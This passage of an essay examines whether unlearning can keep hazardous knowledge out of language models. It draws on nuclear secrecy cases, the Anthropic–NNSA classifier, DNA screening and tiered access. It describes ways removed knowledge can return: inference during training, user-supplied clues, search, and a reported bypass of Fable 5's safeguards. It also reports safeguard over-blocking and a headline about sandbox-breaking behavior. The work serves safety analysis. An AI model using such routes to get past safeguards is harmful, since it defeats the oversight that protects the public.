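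Preventing people from combining permitted facts usually requires restricting the individual facts, as a dispute over army records shows. In the early 1980s a newspaper reporter asked for readiness ratings covering all 168 of the US Army's major combat units. The Army refused, though its own regulation described the ratings of any single unit as unclassified. A district court ordered their release, noting that different people could ask for one unit each. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1982, largely out of deference to the Army's generals. By then the Army had changed its regulation to make each unit's ratings Confidential, which stopped people from assembling the full set through separate requests but meant classifying information it had thought harmless.

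Quist also supports his rule with simple arithmetic. If releasing one unclassified item does no damage, then releasing a thousand does a thousand times zero. He concedes in a footnote that this can fail when officials balance risks against benefits, because risks may add up while benefits overlap. Suppose each of ten passages adds one unit of risk and two of benefit. A labeler who considers them one at a time will keep all ten. But if all ten provide the same benefit, such as teaching students the same technique, keeping them all brings ten units of risk for two of benefit. She should keep only one, but she can't discover this by judging each passage separately, however carefully she does it.

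### An argument with no natural limit

Government lawyers have a broader version of the idea, the "mosaic theory", which holds that an adversary may be able to combine innocuous pieces of information into something revealing. The theory is hard to dispute as a description of how people learn. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observes that in practice it is usually used to argue for withholding information.

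After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Justice Department closed the deportation hearings of everyone it had labeled a "special interest" case. The Nation's *Letter From Newark* describes one of them, a man in New Jersey's refrigerated-snack business with no obvious connection to national security. The Department argued that an outsider could not tell which detail of his hearing might fill a gap in what someone else already knew. One federal appeals court accepted the closures. According to RCFP's *Court affirms openness of immigration proceedings* (2002), another held in August 2002 that automatically closing every such hearing was unconstitutional, and that the government had given no persuasive reason why it could not decide case by case.

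David Pozen, who wrote an article on the mosaic theory as a law student, objected to its "limitless character" in the 2005 WNYC Studios interview *Sum of Its Parts*. Any fact becomes more informative beside other facts, so the theory can justify withholding almost anything. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because the adversary, the missing pieces and the eventual harm may all be unknown. Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which the government had used the argument and lost. He accepted that judges should give weight to what intelligence agencies know, but thought judges should still ask whether a claimed threat was realistic.

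A developer could reason its way to the same position. If a model can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* suggests, someone determined to keep F out of C(K), whatever else the model lost, would delete the chemistry. The obvious restraint is to require anyone who invokes the compilation problem to name the retained items, the conclusion they lead to, and the skill and time the derivation takes. Courts find this difficult because agencies argue that a full explanation would reveal the secret. A developer has less excuse, because it owns the model and its specialists can check in private whether the model can make the feared inference.

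### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the US government tested how far C_r(K) extends when K is a public library and the reasoner is a trained physicist. Officials were worried about how many more countries might acquire nuclear weapons. In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates, to produce a credible design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined the next year, and Pipkorn left in 1966. National Security Archive (2025) recounts the experiment from the surviving records.

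The laboratory tried to keep its own knowledge out of the exercise. The physicists had to avoid classified material, and could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions would not give them hints. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. The exercise did not include engineering or fabrication, according to a laboratory document that the National Security Archive has also published.

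Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and their design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, later opened briefings on the project by saying it had succeeded. He also told Dobson and Selden privately that the device would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

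People disagree about how far this supports the fear that open literature reveals everything. The laboratory's reviewers recalculated the design with computer codes that the physicists did not have, and disagreed with some of their numbers. Censors have removed most of that critique. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed to a surviving passage in which the reviewers called the physicists' confidence in the yield unwarranted, and concluded that there was no evidence the design would have worked. Frank's statement, which the Archive published in 2025, is some evidence that it would have, but it is a one-line judgment from inside the laboratory, and the calculations behind it are still secret. The participants seem to have had little more evidence themselves, since Nuclear Museum reports that they inferred their success partly from how their audiences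 reacted, with officials stunned and scientists unsurprised.

Even a complete success would be weak evidence of what novices could do. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers did not. And a paper design is still far from a weapon. The Archive considers access to nuclear material the largest barrier to proliferation, and Frank thought understanding was much harder to transfer than documents, because so much of it comes from practice and working with experienced colleagues. The experiment suggests that capable specialists with time and computers could make substantial progress on a paper design using what was in the library, and that r contributed a great deal.

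The physicists needed security clearances before they began, because a weapon design is born classified even when someone derives it from public sources. In effect, the law restricts everything in both F and C(K), which deleting training data can't do. Censors also withheld the project's entire bibliography, although every item on it was publicly available. This fits Quist's rule, which allows a compilation to be secret when an expert's judgment went into choosing its contents.

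### Inference during training

*Connecting the Dots* provides the most direct evidence that a language model can do something similar, even before a user asks a question. The researchers hid five well-known cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind labels such as "City 50337". They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 short documents, about 5,000 per hidden city. Each document gave a hidden city's distance or compass direction from a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no single document came close to identifying it. The researchers also added random errors to the distances, in case the model had memorized the true ones.

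When asked directly which city a label stood for, ten separately trained copies of the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When a multiple-choice question listed a typical food of the hidden city's country among foods from neighboring countries, they gave the correct food a probability of 57%. The models had to answer without any training documents in the prompt and without reasoning in writing.

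Other tasks required different kinds of inference:

| Hidden fact | What the training documents contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A simple arithmetic rule, such as "add 14" | Single inputs and outputs | Models could write out most of the simple rules, but struggled with more complex ones |
| How biased a coin is | Individual tosses | Researchers could tell a 70% coin from an 80% one in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, from the odds each model gave |
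| Which two rules are in use, with no label for either | Inputs and outputs from both | Better than the baseline, but poor |

Telling those two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have pooled evidence from many documents. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

The inference probably took place during training, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities and the coins when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt, again without written reasoning. If so, nobody monitoring the finished model would see it combine the clues, since it would already have the fact, as though it had been taught it directly.

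These results are weaker evidence that models can recover removed facts than they may appear. The models already knew about Paris and inferred only that a meaningless label referred to it, which is closer to one of Quist's associations than to the discovery of an unknown fact. The arithmetic rules are a better analogy for discovery, and the models had probably seen few examples of the more unusual ones, such as "add 883", but the rules are very simple. The clues were also far more concentrated than in ordinary training text, which is very unlikely to contain five thousand consistently labeled hints about one removed fact. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that matter for safety, but they were judging GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and models have since become much better at reasoning.

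### Knowledge that comes back through the prompt

A model can also combine what it knows with what a user tells it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this undermines removal even when the removal is perfect. They imagine a model that knows some basic features and defines animals by them:

cat = ears + eyes + tail

tiger = cat + big + striped

zebra = big + striped + gallops

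Suppose a developer removes every trace of tigers from a model but leaves all the features that describe them, because the model needs those for cats and zebras. A user who describes a big striped cat restores the concept, and the model can then reason about tigers about as well as before. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras. This is the same problem as the traveler's distances, except that the user supplies the last piece of information. If U is the text a user supplies, the developer has to keep F out of C_r(K ∪ U) without controlling U.

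Shumailov and colleagues call the effect "ununlearning" and conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect those filters to be imperfect too, since the meaning of a request depends on its context. Refusals also carry risk, because a user who gets answers about twenty chemicals and a refusal on another can infer which one is worth investigating.

*UnUnlearning* presents an argument but no experiment, so it doesn't establish how often this would happen with real hazardous knowledge. The tiger example also makes the user's part look easier than it would usually be, because anyone who can define a tiger already knows roughly what one is. Someone who lacks a specialist's knowledge generally can't supply the missing piece, or recognize that it is missing. The argument is much stronger where the user can find the right document. The open-book test in *Deep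 Ignorance* supports it in that case, since filtered models did well once they had a paper's abstract.

### What working it out costs

The best reply is that removal can be worthwhile even if the inference remains possible. Working something out takes skill and time, and a person who would have followed instructions may not be able to reconstruct them. The developer can then aim to keep F out of C_r(K) only for the values of r that likely attackers have.

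Secrecy officials have long accepted this. Quist writes that one reason to classify technical data is to make an adversary spend its own resources, and mentions that the Manhattan Project used 15 person-years of effort as a guideline when it considered what to declassify. The Nth Country physicists needed only about three person-years, but very few people could have done the same work in that time. Quist gives weight only to effort that requires expertise, and rejects classifying a compilation merely because it was laborious to assemble.

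The reply is sound when the person who wants the answer also has to work it out, but a language model can work it out for them. Suppose the locksmiths' company removes the instructions for opening a particular lock but keeps the patents and the chapters on pins and springs. An apprentice might need a week to derive a working method from those, and a burglar with no training might never manage it. If the assistant can make the same inference in a minute, the burglar's lack of skill no longer protects the lock. Only the limits of the assistant's reasoning do, and developers are working hard to extend those limits for other reasons. WMDP's argument that a user who lacks one component lacks the whole has the same weakness, because it holds only if the model cannot supply the missing component.

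Better reasoning therefore weakens filtering more than it weakens secrecy. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was better than its predecessor at exploiting software flaws even after filtering, which is at least consistent with this. The reply is much weaker when the model makes the inference during training, as happened with the hidden cities, because the developer has then unknowingly done the work of inference, so the user doesn't have to.

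Web search also weakens the reply, because it supplies U without the user having to know what to look for. A model that can search may find the removed fact directly, or find the one other fact it needs to infer it from its remaining knowledge. Much of the expertise that Quist thought worth protecting was knowing which of ten thousand papers matters, and a model with a search tool can do much of that selection.

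Some of the barrier remains. A derivation may contain a mistake that the user cannot detect, much as the Nth Country physicists could not check their design's yield, and neither reasoning nor search provides materials or hands-on skill. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also restrict what it searches for and monitor for long chains of suspicious work. It loses those options if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then connect the model to a search engine and let it reason for as long as they like. For a model with published weights, a test without tools or written reasoning measures removal at the smallest r that any attacker would have.

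## Can the line be written down without revealing what it protects?

Suppose the locksmiths' company learns that a flaw in a popular lock lets anyone open it in seconds. If the company describes the flaw in its specification, labelers will know exactly what to remove, but a burglar who gets a copy will learn about the flaw too. If it writes only "dangerous information about locks", the burglar learns nothing, but two labelers may sort the same passage differently and nobody can show which one is wrong.

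A published forget set can help an attacker even when every document in it is already public. Someone with expertise picked those documents out of millions, so the attacker would not have to search for good hazardous text. *Deep Ignorance* describes that search as the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge.

### Secret guides and official silence

Secrecy officials accept that a precise rule can be as sensitive as the information it covers. Many of the Energy Department's detailed classification guides are classified, and the public sees at most an edited copy, as with CG-HR-3. This works because the people who apply the guides are few, trained and cleared. But outsiders can break the law on nuclear secrets without being allowed to read the guide that lists what is secret.

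Even a question can reveal too much. In October 1978, Congressman Ronald Dellums sent the Department of Energy questions about plutonium production on behalf of the journalist Howard Morland, and the Department classified the questions.

Officials also neither confirm nor deny what other people publish about classified subjects. The policy has to cover false claims as well as true ones. Suppose half the published claims about a secret are true, and officials deny 60% of the false ones but never comment on a true one. Of 100 claims, they would stay silent on 50 true ones and 20 false ones, so a claim they didn't comment on would have a 71% chance of being true, up from 50%. To avoid revealing anything, officials have to stay silent about every claim, which means they cannot correct even dangerous false ones.

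### United States v. Progressive

When Dellums sent those questions, Morland was already working on an article that would make it very hard for officials to stay silent. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, had asked him to write about secrecy in the production of nuclear weapons. He had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months, he visited weapons plants and interviewed employees with the Department's permission. He pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works without access to classified documents. His editors hoped the article would show that secrecy was stifling public debate without protecting the country.

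On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check its technical accuracy. Officials told the editors that much of the article was Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on March 8.

The federal judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* set out both sides' arguments (Warren, 1979). The government said that some of the information had never been published, and that the rest could still be secret if combining it created a danger of immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The second argument uses the compilation problem as grounds for censorship. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the information, that other countries had it or could get it, and that the government was relying on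 conjecture to restrain the press in peacetime. A physicist at one of the Department's laboratories supported the magazine, saying that a competent colleague could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry. But Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the weapons program, said that the public literature did not reveal the concepts Morland described.

Warren sided with the government. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a weapon takes a large industry and many specialists, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American test. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognizing which public facts were relevant. What he called the "disparity of risk" decided the matter. The mistake of wrongly stopping the article could be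 corrected later, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

Critics' objection to the mosaic theory also applies to this reasoning. Almost any restriction looks justified if the harm it is meant to prevent is large enough, however small its probability, and Warren never estimated how much the article raised the probability of war.

He was reluctant to use his power, though, and first offered mediation by a security-cleared panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. When the offer failed, he issued a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

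### What the lawsuit gave away

By suing, the government broke its own rule of silence and implied that the design was correct, since it would hardly have gone to court over a wrong one. Warren went further, writing in a public document that the article was more comprehensive and accurate than anything yet published, and that other public sources suggested several possible designs but none correctly described the American type. This would have helped a foreign weapons team choose among published theories and avoid blind alleys, which was the harm the injunction was meant to prevent.

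In April, scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government's sworn statements had tacitly confirmed Morland's account. The Department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley, *The Daily Californian*, printed it in June. Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not put them in the public domain.

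The injunction also imposed official silence on the magazine, whose editor, Erwin Knoll, complained to MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, that he could not confirm or deny material that other people had published. The main evidence against the article was in secret affidavits. The magazine's lawyers got clearances to read them but could not tell their clients what was in them. Morland and the editors had refused clearances because the required agreements would have stopped them from publishing.

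Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, used classification as a test of accuracy. He held a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first person whose design the Department classified. In August he described his own deductions in an 18-page letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Department classified the letter and obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, but another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it in full on September 16.

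The Justice Department dropped its cases against both publications the next day, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The information was already public, so an injunction could no longer protect it. Knoll put the magazine's legal costs by then at $150,000. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. The magazine had appealed, but the case ended before the appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful.

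The secret court papers may have leaked too. According to a press report of the time, *H-BOMB SCIENTISTS SUSPECTED OF LEAKS*, Energy Department officials saw similar wording in the government's briefs and parts of Hansen's letter. The report also described suspicion of scientists at two laboratories, a few of whose colleagues had read the secret filings to help the defense. The defense lawyers denied any breach, and a year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

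It is hard to say how much damage the lawsuit did, because Morland's article would probably have appeared in spring 1979 anyway. Without the lawsuit, though, readers would have had only a journalist's word that it was right. In *From classified to commonplace*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how the hydrogen bomb secret went from an icon of nuclear secrecy to something in children's textbooks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants*, prosecutors often avoid this kind of exposure by not bringing a case.

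*UnUnlearning* warns that a chatbot's refusals can reveal secrets in the same way, and Hansen's contest would work much faster on a chatbot than it did on the Department.

### A classifier built without the secrets

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, found a way to share part of the boundary. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025 the two organizations announced a classifier for conversations with Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy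 seeking weapons secrets.

Anthropic says that after a year of testing, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed Anthropic's staff to read it and build a classifier from it. They then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran these through the classifier. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA did not have to share classified material and Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations.

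The indicators presumably work because the signs that someone is seeking a secret can be less sensitive than the secret itself. A guard who doesn't know what is in a vault can still notice a visitor who keeps asking about it. But Anthropic has not published the list of indicators, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the real boundary it covers.

In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply roughly how the test was made up. If p is the share of harmful prompts, and all the errors were missed harmful prompts, then:

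(1 − 0.948) × p = 1 − 0.962

p = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so about 80 were benign. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. The exact rate matters because very few people who ask a chatbot about nuclear physics are building a weapon. If ten in 100,000 nuclear conversations were harmful, a classifier with a 3.7% false-alarm rate would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 3,700 innocent ones. At a rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 100 innocent ones, but the test was too small to tell these two rates apart.

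The classifier produced false alarms on real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But such prompts are probably easier to spot than those of someone trying to hide their purpose, and Anthropic has given no error rates for real traffic.

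When the classifier was announced, Anthropic was running it experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could work with NNSA in the same way. In a later statement about work with the Energy Department, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects.

A developer could build a forget set through the same exchange. An agency would supply a list of topics it could safely share, the developer would write or collect examples of what to remove and what to keep, and the agency's experts would correct the labels. The forget set would still be a proxy, because it would omit anything the agency couldn't share. Anyone could also probe the model to find out what was removed, whereas a classifier that only monitors conversations can flag one without telling the user.

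### Matching against a list that nobody can read

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. They need to check customers' orders against a list of hazardous sequences, but a complete and readable list would show an attacker what to order from a less careful company. Customers also want to keep their sequences private. SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses cryptography to address both concerns.

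The system divides an order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece x into a number H(x) by a public rule. A secret key k then turns this into a code, H(x)^k. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes it practically impossible to work back from the code to k. The database stores only the codes of hazardous pieces. The company gets the code for its own piece in three steps:

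1. It picks a random number r and sends H(x)^r to the servers that hold the key.
2. The servers raise this to the power k and send back H(x)^(rk).
3. The company undoes r, which leaves H(x)^k, and looks for that code in the database.

For example, if the prime is 23, H(x) = 3, r = 4 and k = 5, the company sends the remainder of 3⁴ divided by 23, which is 12. The servers raise 12 to the power 5 and return the remainder, 18. To undo the power of 4, the company raises 18 to the power 3 and gets a remainder of 13. That is also the remainder of 3⁵, so if the database contains 13, the piece is a match. The servers received only 12, which reveals nothing about the sequence because r was random. SecureDNA splits the key among several servers so that none can compute codes alone.

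The key is essential because the genomes of known viruses are public. If the database used H(x) without the key, an attacker could convert every published genome and see which ones matched. With the key, the attacker has to send each guess to the servers, which can limit the number of requests. Cryptography doesn't hide the servers' answers, so someone who places enough orders can still learn about the list from the rejections, as Hansen's contestants hoped to learn from classification.

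Text is much harder to screen this way than DNA. The method finds only exact matches, so the database has to include altered versions of a dangerous sequence that might still work. That is feasible for DNA, up to a point, but people can reword a paragraph in too many ways to list, and a single changed word would prevent a match. The method would be better suited to finding exact copies of known passages. For example, the Energy Department could encode passages from documents it released by mistake, and developers could search their training data for copies without receiving the passages. The developer would still learn from a match that one of its documents contained a secret, so the software should delete the document without showing it to anyone.

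Unlearning requires more than matching, because the training algorithm has to process the forget text itself. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for training a large model. It would be more practical for a vetted team to run the unlearning in a secure facility and return only the changed weights to the developer. Even then, anyone with both the original and the unlearned model could ask them the same questions and see where the answers differed. A developer that releases the weights of an unlearned model should therefore avoid releasing the original.

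### Who can check a hidden forget set?

Secrecy also hides mistakes and misuse. If a company keeps its forget set secret, outsiders can't tell whether a careless labeler has filled it with ordinary medical information or the company has added material that embarrasses it.

Outsiders can detect some of these errors without seeing the forget set. They can check for over-removal by testing the model on neighboring subjects, and anyone who did this in the WMDP experiments would have seen the loss of introductory virology. To check for under-removal, auditors need to know what should have been removed and have hazardous questions to test for it, so only people trusted with that knowledge can do this part of the audit.

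Government experts are the obvious reviewers for nuclear weapons, where the law already restricts who may know what. However, NNSA both wrote the indicators and judged the labels, so it could check whether the classifier followed its list but could not independently check whether the list was right. Warren's mediation panel would have been more balanced because it gave seats to the press, which an overly broad rule would have harmed most. A comparable panel for a biology forget set might include a vaccine researcher and a clinician along with the biosecurity specialists. The panel would have to be small and its members vetted, because each additional reader could leak the material.

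Courts disagree about how far to insist on such access. In 2022 the US Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm information about a CIA detention site that was already widely known. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the majority thought the government might be unable to justify its secrecy without exposing the secret, while Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted a judge to examine the evidence in private first. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, a law review article about police methods that are kept secret, proposes that a judge should normally order the police to disclose information if the court can protect it at least as well as they did. This test would also suit AI developers. Under it, a developer whose own engineers can open the forget set on their laptops would have little excuse for refusing an auditor who would read it in a locked room.

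For everyone else, a developer can publish descriptions of the categories it removed and the nearby subjects it meant to keep. It can also publish error rates, as the auditors of the National Archives did in 2006 for records that remained closed to the public. Readers can interpret those rates only if they know how many items the auditors checked, how they chose them, and how many were harmless, so the missing count of benign prompts matters in Anthropic's test. Experts who have read the forget set can also sign a statement about it. Without seeing any of the passages, readers would learn much more from a statement that three named virologists separately labeled 500 randomly chosen passages and disagreed on 60 than from a bare assurance that the set is appropriate.

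The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the forget set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor who received the set later could then confirm that it was the one the developer had used. Adding a random string to the set before computing the fingerprint would keep outsiders from testing guesses about its contents. The fingerprint would not show whether those contents were well chosen.

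Small developers can struggle even to find out where the boundary lies. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that the law used against *The Progressive* could apply to a model's answers, and perhaps to an open model's weights if people can extract nuclear secrets from them. The case gives this argument weak support, because the government dropped it while the appeal was pending and, as Zhang and Henderson acknowledge, it does not bind other courts. But their practical point holds even if the legal argument fails. A few large companies can ask the government in private which knowledge worries it, while a university group about to release a model's weights may have nobody to ask. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process for evaluating such models before release. They also question whether restricting information is still the right approach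 if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct the secrets, and suggest focusing more on later barriers.

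## What do legitimate users lose, and who should get exceptions?

Wherever a developer draws the line, some people will have a good reason to want the removed knowledge. Others will lose harmless knowledge that was removed along with it, and that loss is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance where to look.

### Gaps that benchmarks miss

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such gaps. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the forget set doesn't answer, and that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. They tested four unlearning methods, including RMU on Zephyr-7B, and searched for holes in two ways.

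To search near the forget set, they took five keywords from each of 200 WMDP biology papers and had a language model write a harmless, open-ended question about each keyword. They discarded invalid questions and any that a forget paper could answer, which left 105 of 1,000. To search more widely, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, with the highest reward for a sensible question that got gibberish in reply. After filtering and removing near-duplicates, 75 of these questions remained. Another language model graded all the answers from 1 to 10.

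| Test of Zephyr-7B | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions near the forget set, average grade | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Questions from the wider search, average grade | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversation, average grade | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 58.5% | 57.4% |

After RMU, the model got the lowest possible grade on 46% of the nearby questions and on 74 of the 75 from the wider search. The wider search kept only questions the model had already failed, so its result doesn't show how often the model would fail an ordinary user. The 46% is more informative because the nearby questions were written without reference to the unlearned model's answers. The unlearned model could not give a coherent answer to one question from the wider search, about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. This fits the earlier result that the model's performance on introductory virology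 dropped to chance after RMU.

The definition also leaves out some losses of harmless knowledge. Ko and colleagues think they had to discard so many nearby questions because WMDP's forget papers contain a lot of ordinary biology. If one of those papers explains how a common vaccine works and the model can no longer explain it, a clinician has lost something useful, but the loss doesn't count as a hole.

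Multiple-choice averages miss these gaps partly because the model only has to pick an answer, not write one. A small topic also has little effect on an average, as with virology in the overall MMLU score. Finally, a fixed set of questions can miss gaps that differ from one unlearning method to another.

Ko and colleagues tried to repair a model unlearned with another method. Training it on the questions where they had found holes raised its grades, but also brought back harmful answers to 10% of the forget prompts in one version and 90% in another. They then added 700 of those questions to the retain set and unlearned the original model again. The harmful answers did not return over three such rounds, but each new search found more holes. Some of these holes may have opened because they kept the retain set at 817 examples, so the new questions replaced most of the old ones.

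Work from 2026 suggests that better-chosen examples can help. In Peleg and colleagues' experiments with the Challenger disaster, using a finer data set recovered most of the lost accuracy, though the target was a single event. Kim and colleagues found that trying to make a model forget facts it had never learned damaged its knowledge of unrelated people, so adding extra facts to a forget set as a precaution can also do harm.

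### Who has complained

The documented complaints are about safeguards that block requests, not unlearning, but they are a fair guide to which users unlearning would affect. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users later reported harmless requests triggering the safeguards and sessions stopping partway through a task.

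Anthropic had expected this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained it, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier blocks were of requests that Anthropic now considers harmless, so the old classifier's precision was at most about 15%.

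The change mainly helped patients interpreting lab results, students and teachers, and clinicians. It did little for vaccine and drug researchers, because Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. These researchers' work is hard to distinguish from an attacker's. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

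Security engineers had similar trouble with Anthropic's other models. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking the programming tool Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers record changes to their code. A safeguard blocked the question. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked when asking about a worm that was attacking Claude Code. These anecdotes show what kinds of mistakes the safeguards make but not how often they make them.

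Anthropic has published relative figures for how often its safeguards intervene. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Early tests of Fable 5.2 found a further drop of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The drops reflect both better classification and changes to what is blocked. Fable 5.1 blocked less partly because Anthropic had started to let it look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards just as robust, but a count of blocks can't show how many harmful requests get through.

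Users of an unlearned model get no notice that knowledge has been removed, whereas a blocked user knows what happened and gets an answer from an older model. The unlearned model may produce gibberish, or a plausible mistake that a nurse or teacher has no reason to question, so the developer may never receive the complaints that would lead it to correct the boundary.

### The same model with different safeguards

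The main answer to these losses is tiered access, also called structured or trusted access, in which the public gets a restricted model and approved users get a fuller one. Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers by May 2025. By September 2026 it was offering one model in two versions, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for approved users. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9 and also share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organizations apply for Mythos through a cybersecurity or life sciences program.

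Fable blocks most biology research, exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. A legitimate user therefore loses the difference in ability between Fable and the older model, which may be small for a textbook question and large for a research project.

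Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing and exploit writing | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
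| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with virology. Applicants have to verify their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic retains their data by default to watch for misuse.

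OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the model still refuses to help with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". Institutions apply through their account representative, which excludes scientists whose employers have no contract. OpenAI describes its criteria to applicants only in general terms, while Anthropic lists the evidence required for each tier of its cybersecurity program.

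These programs restrict use but do not remove knowledge, since Fable's weights contain all the knowledge that Mythos's do. Anthropic can therefore grant an exception by changing the safeguards, but someone who gets past Fable's classifiers can reach the same knowledge without approval. DIGIT reports that in June, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has tried yet.

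### Exceptions when the knowledge is gone

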